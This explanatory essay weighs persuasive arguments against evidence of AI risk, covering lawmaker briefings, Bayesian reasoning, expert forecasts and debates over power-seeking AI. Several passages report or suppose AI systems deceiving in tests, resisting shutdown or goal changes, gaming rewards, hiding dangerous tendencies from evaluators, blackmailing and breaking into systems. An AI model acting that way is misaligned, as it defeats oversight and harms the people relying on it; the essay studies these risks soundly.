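# Persuading Policymakers About AI Risk and Showing That the Risk Is Real

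## What separates a persuasive argument from evidence of risk?

People who warn governments about artificial intelligence usually have one of two kinds of harm in mind. Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with the help of an AI system, for instance by asking a chatbot how to make a chemical weapon. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Either could in principle become an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The persuasive effect of a warning is how much it changes what an audience believes or does, whether or not the warning is sound. Its evidential weight is how much it should change the audience's estimate of the probability that the harm will happen. Advocates, meaning anyone who seeks a decision from policymakers, need their warnings to be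 persuasive, while policymakers need evidential weight and often have trouble distinguishing it from persuasive effect.

Take a briefing in the UK Parliament. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes how she opens such meetings on behalf of ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If she simply says that AI poses an extinction risk, the legislator asks "How so?", and she thinks she lacks the standing to answer convincingly. So she begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies called in 2023 for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority, and she hands over the list of names. The legislator reads down the page, sometimes remarks that even Bill Gates is on it, and begins to pay attention. One in three of the lawmakers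 she met went on to support the campaign in public. By July 2026 the total had passed 125, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

This legislator has learned that some well-informed people were willing to sign a warning. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which they signed, is a single sentence with no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would come about. The legislator's opinion may have changed a lot on the basis of little evidence about the danger.

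### Who the policymakers are, and how little time they have

The audience for such a briefing includes legislators, their staff, ministers, and the officials who advise ministers. Few of them can check what they hear. British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have no staff at all. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met knew AI mostly through occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. Her 45-minute briefing gave many of them a rare chance to ask basic questions.

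American legislators have larger offices but not much more time. Roll Call's *All Work?* (2014) reports that members of Congress average about 13 meetings a day. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *The Member Perspective*, a small survey of 25 House members, respondents spent only 35% of their time in Washington on all legislative and policy work. Brookings' *From staff cuts to lagging technology, Congress has a capacity problem* describes a 2017 survey of 184 senior congressional aides, in which 6% were very satisfied that members had adequate time and resources to understand and deliberate on policy, and 62% were dissatisfied. Those figures are old, and the Congressional Management Foundation found that many measures of capacity improved between early 2022 and late 2023.

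Staff do much of the reading. *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (Kirshenbaum, 2024) describes how they bring knowledge to members, draft legislation and make recommendations. Staff are stretched too, with the average legislative staffer working on two to six issue areas every day, according to the *Congressional Capacity Brief*.

### Three questions in one briefing

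A legislator with three quarters of an hour will probably come away with a single verdict, for or against. The briefing has nevertheless raised three separate questions:

- The risk question: how probable is the harm, and how large would it be?
- The persuasion question: does the argument change minds?
- The policy question: is the proposed policy worth its cost?

Evidence that a campaign persuades policymakers can easily be mistaken for evidence that AI is dangerous. An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, compares the group's recruitment of lawmakers with that of eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote. It rates further funding as among the most cost-effective options for people who already take the extinction risk seriously. This is a reasonable way to study persuasion, but the analysis assumes the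 danger, so it cannot also be a reason to believe in it. Doubling ControlAI's supporters would not change how dangerous AI systems are unless those supporters passed a law.

Survey questions sometimes fail to distinguish persuasiveness from evidence. AI Impacts, a research group, published ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk, each with counterarguments, and polled readers on whether they found each one "compelling". A reader might say yes because the argument raised their estimate of the risk, or because it expressed clearly what they already believed. One commenter wanted a more quantitative way to answer, because all ten arguments seemed to be cause for concern but on very different scales.

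The risk question also needs an answer for each kind of harm. One argument AI Impacts lists is that AI will speed up the development of dangerous tools and put them in more hands. The obvious reply is that people do not deploy every catastrophic technology they develop. Another argument is that people will lose control of events by handing more and more decisions to systems that decide better than they do. Critics answer that people already own software that far outperforms them at its task, and they have not become powerless. A study in which a chatbot helped a novice to grow a pathogen would matter a great deal to the argument about tools and hardly at all to the one about control. In a 2025 speech in Munich that García Martínez quotes to lawmakers, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, distinguished the two by warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as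 from malicious people.

Nor does a grave risk justify whatever policy an advocate attaches to it. Write *p* for the probability of the harm, *L* for the size of the loss, *r* for the fraction of the risk that the policy would remove, and *C* for the policy's cost. On a simple expected-value reckoning the policy is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

A bill that would remove none of the risk (*r* = 0) fails this test however large *p* is. A cheap and effective measure can pass even when *p* is small, which is why people who don't expect a fire still buy smoke alarms. The sizes of *r* and *C* depend on engineering, law and economics, and a list of distinguished signatories doesn't help estimate either.

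ControlAI's own campaign shows how far a policy proposal can change while the warning behind it stays the same. The statement its supporters endorsed calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the group has since turned to arguing for a prohibition on superintelligence. It has also drafted a bill to that end, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Regulation and prohibition differ greatly in the burdens they impose and in how much risk they might remove. A legislator could accept every word about extinction and support one, both or neither. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask, reasonably, what he or she could do about the risk.

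### How to measure evidential weight

The usual measure is the likelihood ratio. Call the claim H and the observation E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) defines the ratio as the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

A ratio of 1 means that the observation is equally likely either way and so carries no information about the claim. Above 1 it favours the claim, below 1 it counts against it. Bayes' rule then gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

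odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose our legislator starts with a 10% probability (the "prior") that AI systems will escape human control this century with catastrophic results. Suppose also that eminent scientists and executives would have signed such a warning with probability 60% if that is going to happen and 30% if it is not, since eminent people sometimes sign warnings about things that never happen. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The prior odds are 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 2 gives odds of 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2 / (2 + 9), or about 18%.

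So the list of names is evidence, and it should move the legislator from 10% to 18%. If the legislator leaves the meeting at 60% instead, the odds have risen from 1 to 9 to 3 to 2, a factor of 13.5. But if there was a 30% chance of seeing those signatures even if the danger were not real, they could justify multiplying the odds by at most 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, and that much only if they were certain to appear when the danger is real. The list would then have persuaded the legislator far more than it should have as evidence. It can also persuade too little, as when a legislator dismisses it and stays at 10%.

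How far someone's estimate moves in percentage points is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because the movement depends heavily on where they started. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises an estimate of 50% to 67%, but an estimate of 1% only to about 2%.

Most disputes about a warning of this kind are about the 30%, the chance that people would sign it even if the danger were not real. Some parliamentarians object that technology executives talk up their products' dangers to attract investment. If so, the executives would have signed whether or not the danger was real, and the ratio falls towards 1. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks and that some employees were willing to forfeit equity worth millions to do the same. This may not be enough, but it is the right sort of answer, because she is trying to show that the warnings would have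 been less likely if there were no danger. AI Impacts objects instead that expert groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Experts who cannot tell a dangerous future from a safe one would sign about as readily in either case.

Who signed a statement about AI risk can be evidence of that risk as well as a means of persuasion, although textbooks often list the appeal to authority among the fallacies. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* sets out a Bayesian view in which the characteristics of a source have evidential value in a broad range of circumstances. A competent and honest witness is more likely to raise the alarm when there is a danger than when there isn't.

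A detail about the source matters as evidence only if it changes the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the source's warning would be if the risk were real, divided by how probable it would be if the risk were not real. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) identifies Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Hinton's Nobel Prize in 2024 made his signature more impressive to a legislator, but it did not change what he knew about AI when he signed in May 2023.

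When many people endorse a claim, the likelihood ratios of their endorsements can be multiplied only if the endorsements are independent, given whether the claim is true. Ten independent signatures with a ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by 1,024. People who have read the same papers and talked to one another are far from independent, and the organisers of the AI Impacts poll gave a similar reason for not asking readers to put a ratio on each argument.

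### Two properties that vary separately

An argument can be persuasive, provide good evidence, do both, or do neither. The table gives hypothetical examples in which someone is considering buying a used car and the claim is that it will soon break down.

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasive** | A mechanic lifts the car and shows the buyer a large crack in the engine block. | A friend tells a vivid story about the night when the same model left her stranded. |
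| **Not persuasive** | A dense table of repair records for 40,000 cars of that model shows a high failure rate, and the buyer skips it. | A stranger in the car park mutters that green cars are unlucky. |

In *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, Younan and Martire (2021) had American adults eligible for jury service read a psychologist's testimony that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. In the high-quality version, the psychologist had interviewed the man for 15 hours and used a validated method. In the low-quality version, the interview took 30 minutes and the psychologist had altered the method. The researchers also made the psychologist either warm and modest or arrogant and rude. Readers rated the persuasiveness of the high-quality testimony at 84.5 out of 100 when the psychologist was likeable and 72.8 when the psychologist was unpleasant. The ratings for the low-quality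 testimony were 62.7 and 47.9.

The expert's manner made a difference of 12 to 15 points, though it had no bearing on whether the man was dangerous. The quality of the evidence made a larger difference, 22 to 25 points, and the rude expert with good evidence scored higher than the charming one with bad evidence. Likeability did not predict which sentence the readers chose. These results are mildly encouraging, but the readers could see the expert's methods and track record, which a legislator in a short meeting usually cannot.

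A persuasive argument can also be evidence of risk. The wish to persuade is not a sign that a claim is false. A doctor who badly wants a patient to stop smoking is still right about lung cancer. But an advocate's aim may affect which true facts the advocate mentions, and that affects how much to conclude from the whole presentation.

Sound arguments fail to persuade for equally ordinary reasons. One parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Someone with that experience of AI may dismiss a careful argument about much more capable systems before working through it.

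Adding a valid but weak argument can make a case less persuasive. In experiments reported in *The paradox of argument strength*, on topics that included railway construction and a full-body health check, a strong argument persuaded people less when a clearly weak one accompanied it, apparently because they averaged the two instead of adding them. By Bayes' rule, an independent argument with a likelihood ratio slightly above 1 should strengthen the case a little. An advocate who gave a minister every relevant consideration, including the minor ones, might therefore do worse than a rival who mentioned only the best ones.

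## What evidence is there that AI risk is real?

A legislator who looks beyond the list of signatories will find a long argument about how capable AI systems would behave, many expert estimates, and a growing collection of tests and incidents involving real systems. A likelihood ratio applies most directly to the tests and incidents. The argument shows what would follow if certain assumptions were true. An expert's estimate is second-hand evidence, and its value depends on how well the expert weighs the argument, tests and incidents.

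### The argument that capable systems would seek power

The best-known argument for loss of control starts from the difficulty of specifying what we want. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat. An AI system with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing its goal, because these things help with almost any goal. If it were also far more capable than people, they might be unable to correct it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version in which the system becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.

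A more careful version of the argument doesn't rely on runaway self-improvement. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the worry into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had come true. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what they would gain from power over people.

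Such systems could have the wrong goals because developers select AI systems that score well on behaviour they can measure, but do not directly control or understand the objectives that result. A system can therefore score well for the wrong reasons. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked dry, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A capable system with this kind of flaw would work against the people trying to deal with it, unlike a crashed plane or a melted reactor.

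People might still correct the problem in time. Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", early failures that people notice and contain, and he thinks these could lead to product recalls, new laws or even international bans. Accidents did a lot to curb nuclear power, for instance. But correction could fail if capabilities grew too quickly for anyone to learn from the failures, if cautious developers lost out to reckless ones, or if systems behaved well only while open defiance was likely to be detected and punished.

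Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5% by 2070, and a year later he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asks readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who were already worried about it.

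In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a panel of superforecasters about the same steps. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of forecasting on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. Carlsmith's employer paid for the exercise.

| Step, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
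| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | about 5% | about 0.2% |

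The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technology but far more optimistic about what people would do once it began to go wrong. Better evidence that AI is becoming powerful would do little to bring their views closer, because the superforecasters already believed that it was. Part of their disagreement about the last step is ethical, because it depends on how bad a future under AI control would be.

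The panel's overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of its answers to the separate steps. The medians for the steps need not multiply to the overall median, but the gap shows how much the result can depend on how the question is asked. Splitting an argument into many steps may push the answer down, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. Catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps. Asking a single direct question can push the answer up, because people can easily overlook how many things would have to go wrong.

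### Would they seek that much power?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument goes wrong when it infers that agents will pursue power from the fact that power is useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values. To show that catastrophe is likely, one has to show that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue some goal so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and concludes that the leading arguments for it do not establish it.

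Thorstad accepts that AI systems often acquire goals slightly different from the ones their developers intended. For example, an agent that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But that was a very simple system, and a goal can be wrong without being catastrophically wrong, as with an AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea. He adds that language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, which he admits is far from the best model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

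That exchange counts against the old worry that a machine would take its instructions too literally. But it is almost no evidence of what a model values, because a model with decent values and one that had merely learned which answers people approve of would both answer this way. Thorstad concedes that a system intent on disempowering people would be unlikely to announce it.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is the default. The best-known result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, from 2021. In a simplified example, shutting down leads to outcome A, while staying on lets a system choose between B and C. If we have no idea what the system wants, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a two-in-three chance that it will prefer to stay on. If staying on gives it a choice of 99 outcomes, the chance rises to 99 in 100.

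Thorstad has three replies:

- Avoiding shutdown is a long way from taking over the world. The theorem concerns the first, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that systems would go on to gather resources at others' expense.
- The counting can be made to favour something harmless. Replace the single shutdown outcome with an enormous network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where a system can do nothing except count sheep and from which it can never return. By the same reasoning most systems would go in. If that seems silly, because any sensible system would regard all those states as much the same, then counting outcomes is a poor guide to shutdown as well.
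- Training does not pick goals out of a hat. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One can write down the opposite preferences just as easily, but it doesn't follow that he nearly had them.

The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which appeared a year before this version of the paper and responded to an earlier draft and to similar doubts from another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about. He assumes we know nothing about the agent's goals except that it pursues them consistently, by maximising expected utility. He proves that such an agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one under each of four precise definitions of "a wider range", and strictly more likely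 under three of them.

Tarsney also proves that often neither of two positions can be said to give an agent more power, which helps the sceptics. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have to choose between a veto and a boost. The veto would let it rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. The boost would let it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the rest should take the veto, because the boost would leave a 1/6 chance of the outcome it hates. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest should take the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. The better option depends on the agent's goals, so someone who knew nothing about them could not predict which it would choose.

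This difficulty largely disappears when one of the options is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything with near-certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find that power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. The theorems predict much less in a world full of rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for anything like absolute power. Much therefore depends on whether any AI system will ever have a good chance of dominating everyone else.

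Tarsney successfully defends one premise, but he does not answer the point about the old lady, and he acknowledges that he has given no reason to think the goals of real systems will resemble random ones. He is also unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. We can fairly conclude that a system whose goals we knew nothing about would be dangerous if it came within reach of decisive power. How much we will know about a real system's goals depends on how well developers can shape and inspect them, which no theorem of this sort can settle.

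### What experts estimate, and whether they can persuade one another

AI Impacts reports that the median members of various expert groups often put the probability of extinction or a similar disaster from AI between 0.4% and 5%. In its own 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, the median estimate was a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

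The survey also gives a reason to be cautious about its figures. The organisers asked some of the researchers a narrower question, about the chance of the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. The researchers were apparently reporting how concerned they were, and the wording of the question could easily double the number they gave. A policymaker can conclude from the survey that many people in the field take the danger seriously, but can learn little from it about whether the right figure is 2% or 20%.

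AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to compare experts with superforecasters. Over several months, 169 participants estimated the risks from many dangers, first alone and then in teams that eventually mixed the two groups. The organisers rewarded good explanations and successful persuasion as well as accuracy. The table gives the median estimates for AI by 2100, as reported in *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

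| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.4% | 3% |

After months of argument, with rewards for persuading the other side, neither group had persuaded the other much, and they remained nearly as far apart as at the start. That by itself doesn't show that either side's evidence was bad. The participants may not have argued very hard, and one of them later wrote that there was barely any arguing in their part of the tournament.

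The Institute tried again in 2023 with fewer people and with AI as the only subject. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The project lasted eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent about 80 hours on it. The sceptics initially put the risk at roughly 0.1% and the concerned group at roughly 25%, and the two groups converged very little. Neither group was a random sample of informed opinion, and the concerned participants had been suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community.

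In 2025 the Institute checked the short-range forecasts from the 2022 tournament against what had happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts 8.6%. An AI system reached it that July. On this question alone, the outcome favours the experts' view of the pace of AI by a factor of 8.6 / 2.3, or nearly four. Over the whole set of short-range questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and there was no clear relation between how accurate people had been and how dangerous they thought AI was, so officials can't use this test to decide whose estimate of the risk to adopt.

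In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions that guests had expressed on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82% reached contradictory conclusions. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, rather than from present-day facts. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The analysis covers only what the guests said, not whether they were right.

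### What tests of real systems can show

Tests of what AI systems can do are the easiest evidence to check. They bear mainly on the first assumption of the power-seeking argument, that sufficiently capable systems are on the way. When a system does well at a task that people expected to stay out of reach, anyone who doubted that assumption should take it more seriously. But a system is about equally likely to succeed at mathematics whether or not its goals are dangerous, so its success is almost no evidence about those goals. Success bears only indirectly on the size of the possible harm, since a more capable system could do more damage if something else went wrong.

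Tests of model behaviour give more direct evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, mentions one study in which models kept up a deception 85% of the time and another in which they advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. These figures are fairly precise, but they are frequencies within a particular set-up. Lohn points out, for example, that no one knows how far leaders would defer to an AI's advice in a nuclear crisis, or how well a simulation based on the Cold War of about 1958 to 1962 represents a world with several nuclear rivals.

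Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from such a frequency would require knowing how often the same conditions occur outside the laboratory, whether anyone would notice in time, and how far the damage would spread. The tests don't establish any of this. But they can show that a kind of behaviour is possible, which is valuable when critics have said it isn't. Much of the argument in 2026 concerns experiments in which a model resorted to blackmail and incidents in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems.

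Good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards if the system can recognise the test, because a dangerous system would also behave well during it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition for the danger that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith's six steps do not state this precondition separately.

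The case for worrying about misuse doesn't depend on any assumption about AI systems' goals, because the malicious goals belong to people. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers took an AI system designed to find medicines and used it to look for poisons. It generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known weapon. This is good evidence that such a tool can help with design, but somebody would still have to make the substance in quantity and release it. Controlled trials can measure how much AI helps with some of these stages, which makes the probability of misuse easier to study than the probability of an AI takeover.

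The misuse argument is weaker when the claim is extinction. A chemical attack could kill thousands of people without threatening humanity. AI Impacts notes that technologies destructive enough to threaten humanity may not be feasible soon, even with help from quite advanced AI. A policymaker may well care about thousands of deaths, but an advocate who argues from them to human extinction needs further evidence.

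### Can a probability of catastrophe guide policy?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can justify a probability by citing past cases, as an insurer does, or by deriving it from a well-tested theory. Without either, the forecaster can cite a record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is available here. No new technology has ever wiped out humanity, no theory yields the number, and success at forecasting elections does not show that a person can forecast extinction. They conclude that such estimates are guesses that look more exact than they are.

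The objection about track records is hard to answer. Checking whether a forecaster should have said 3% or 0.4% requires a long run of similar cases. In a hundred cases, a 3% risk would produce about three disasters, and a 0.4% risk would probably produce none. No such run exists for human extinction, and if extinction happened, no one would be left to score the forecasts.

These estimates can still be useful. By the expected-value rule, a policy is worth adopting if the probability of the harm exceeds *C* / (*r* × *L*), where *C* is the policy's cost, *r* is the fraction of the risk it removes, and *L* is the loss if the harm occurs. Suppose a policy costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk, and the loss is valued at $100 trillion, which is roughly one year's world output and so a very low value for extinction. The threshold is then 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.4% and the domain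 experts' 3% are both above it, so an official who trusts the other figures need not choose between them. If the policy costs $200 billion, the threshold rises to 2%, and only the domain experts' estimate exceeds it, so the official has to decide whom to believe. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4% and still thinks it justifies major efforts.

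Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. This approach works well for cheap measures, but it is less helpful for judging a prohibition on superintelligence, which could be very expensive and whose merits depend heavily on how likely the harm is.

Lohn, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, also objects to relying on a single probability. He recommends asking how strong the evidence is on each side. Suppose you have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. You know that one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence gives you a confidence of 1/6 that a star will come up, which Lohn calls Belief. The two blank faces can't produce a star, so the probability is at most 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. If someone insists on a single probability, you might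 say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. But that answer hides the gap between 1/6 and 4/6, which represents what you don't know.

For AI, this means splitting an opinion into three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. An expert who gives a probability of 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which is a firm view that catastrophe is unlikely. But the expert might also mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The probability is still 25%, because the ratio of the first two numbers is the same, but this expert is admitting to knowing almost nothing. A minister would want to know which the expert meant. Lohn therefore suggests that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

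Those are good questions for a 45-minute briefing because they make it harder for an advocate to pass off confidence as knowledge. But the minister can't decide what to do from them alone, because the ignorant expert's view is compatible with anything from 0.1% to 99.7%, and most policies that anyone would seriously debate have a threshold in that range.

Governments deciding whether to wait for better evidence face what the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls the "evidence dilemma". Measures adopted early on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or needlessly burdensome, but governments that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared for a harm that develops quickly. The danger of waiting depends largely on whether warning shots come before a catastrophe. If Carlsmith is right to expect a good number of them, governments will have chances to learn. But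 if AI systems conceal dangerous tendencies until they can act on them successfully, governments may not get decisive evidence until the catastrophe happens.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof biases policy towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. AI companies also control much of the relevant information and can choose what to release. Casper and his colleagues point out that tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research while the evidence against smoking accumulated. This is a good reason to be suspicious when an interested party asks for delay, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, because a company would also resist regulation of a safe product.

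They propose that governments regulate partly to gather information, for instance by requiring developers to document their most capable systems, report serious incidents and give outside researchers access. Such rules might remove little risk by themselves, but they would be comparatively cheap, and a legislator could support them without deciding whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.4% or 25%.

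## What moves policymakers?

Most legislators will never review the evidence on AI risk themselves. They hear about it through emails, briefings and talks, and researchers have run experiments on how officials respond to such messages. Some of these experiments measure only whether an official pays attention, while others measure whether the official changes their opinion or publicly supports a bill.

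### What gets an official's attention

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, two political scientists working with a leading AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States about AI policy (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). They randomly assigned each office to receive one of six emails. The emails contained a story, expert information, or only background on the think tank, and each type had one version about technological competition and one about the ethical implications of AI. The competition story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

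All the emails invited the recipient to a webinar for state legislators. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked through to the further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the background email, expert information raised this engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. In their own summary of the work, they add that the ethical emails did as well as the ones about competition, regardless of political party.

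These are relative increases, so they can sound larger than they are. If 3 offices in 100 had responded to the background email, a 34% increase would mean that about 4 in 100 responded to a story. More importantly, the experiment measured clicks and attendance, not beliefs or votes. A staffer might have clicked out of curiosity, and a legislator might have attended the webinar and disagreed with all of it. The ethical emails also concerned harms that had already happened to identifiable people, so the result is a poor guide to how legislators would react to a warning about extinction.

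The experiment shows that legislators' interest in a piece of evidence is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. The arrest of one innocent man proves that facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest, but a legislator deciding how to regulate it would also want to know how often this happens, which a fact sheet could show and a single story can't. Since the two kinds of email attracted about the same interest, an advocate who cared only about engagement would have no reason to send the more informative one.

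Politicians do take an interest in statistics, however. Senninger and Seeberg, in *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, compared four things that might draw a politician to a problem: public concern about it, attention from rival parties, news stories and statistics. They emailed more than 6,000 political candidates in Denmark and offered each a tailored report with randomly varied contents. Statistics and public opinion drew the most interest, according to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*. Officials need statistics on the scale of a problem to judge a risk, whereas public opinion mostly helps them judge how ignoring the problem would hurt them at the next election.

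Vividness can make a risk feel closer without adding any information about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people to write a story with an AI system about their own lives under a different policy future. One experiment, with 1,007 participants, concerned science funding, and the other, with 894, concerned attacks on satellites. The personal stories made the risk feel closer than an expert-written vignette on the same topic did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The system could have written an equally absorbing story about a negligible risk, so as evidence that the risk is real, the story has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The participants were members of the public, not policymakers, and a risk can feel close without seeming probable.

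### Do officials change their minds?

Many people think politicians accept studies that suit their party and find faults in those that don't. Political scientists call this motivated reasoning and have documented many such biases in how people evaluate political information. If elected officials are at least as biased as everyone else, evidence about AI will influence only those who already wanted to hear it.

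Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, suspected that officials might be different, because their mistakes affect the people they represent. He surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats, much as evidence that rent control reduces the supply of housing would please more Republicans than Democrats. Lee compared officials with one another and also measured how the same officials' answers changed. Their beliefs and policy preferences both moved towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their side.

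This contradicts the claim that politicians only reason towards their own side's position. In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's published code and reproduced the results almost perfectly, with a few minor inconsistencies. That rules out many mistakes in the analysis, but they didn't repeat the survey with new officials.

However, Lee's officials were answering a survey, so changing their answers didn't hurt their standing with their party or donors. They were also reading findings that experts had already established. Someone who briefs a legislator on extinction from AI can't cite a similar consensus, since informed estimates of the risk range from a fraction of a percent to 25% or more. Lee's experiment suggests that officials will listen when experts agree, but it doesn't show how they respond to disagreement among experts.

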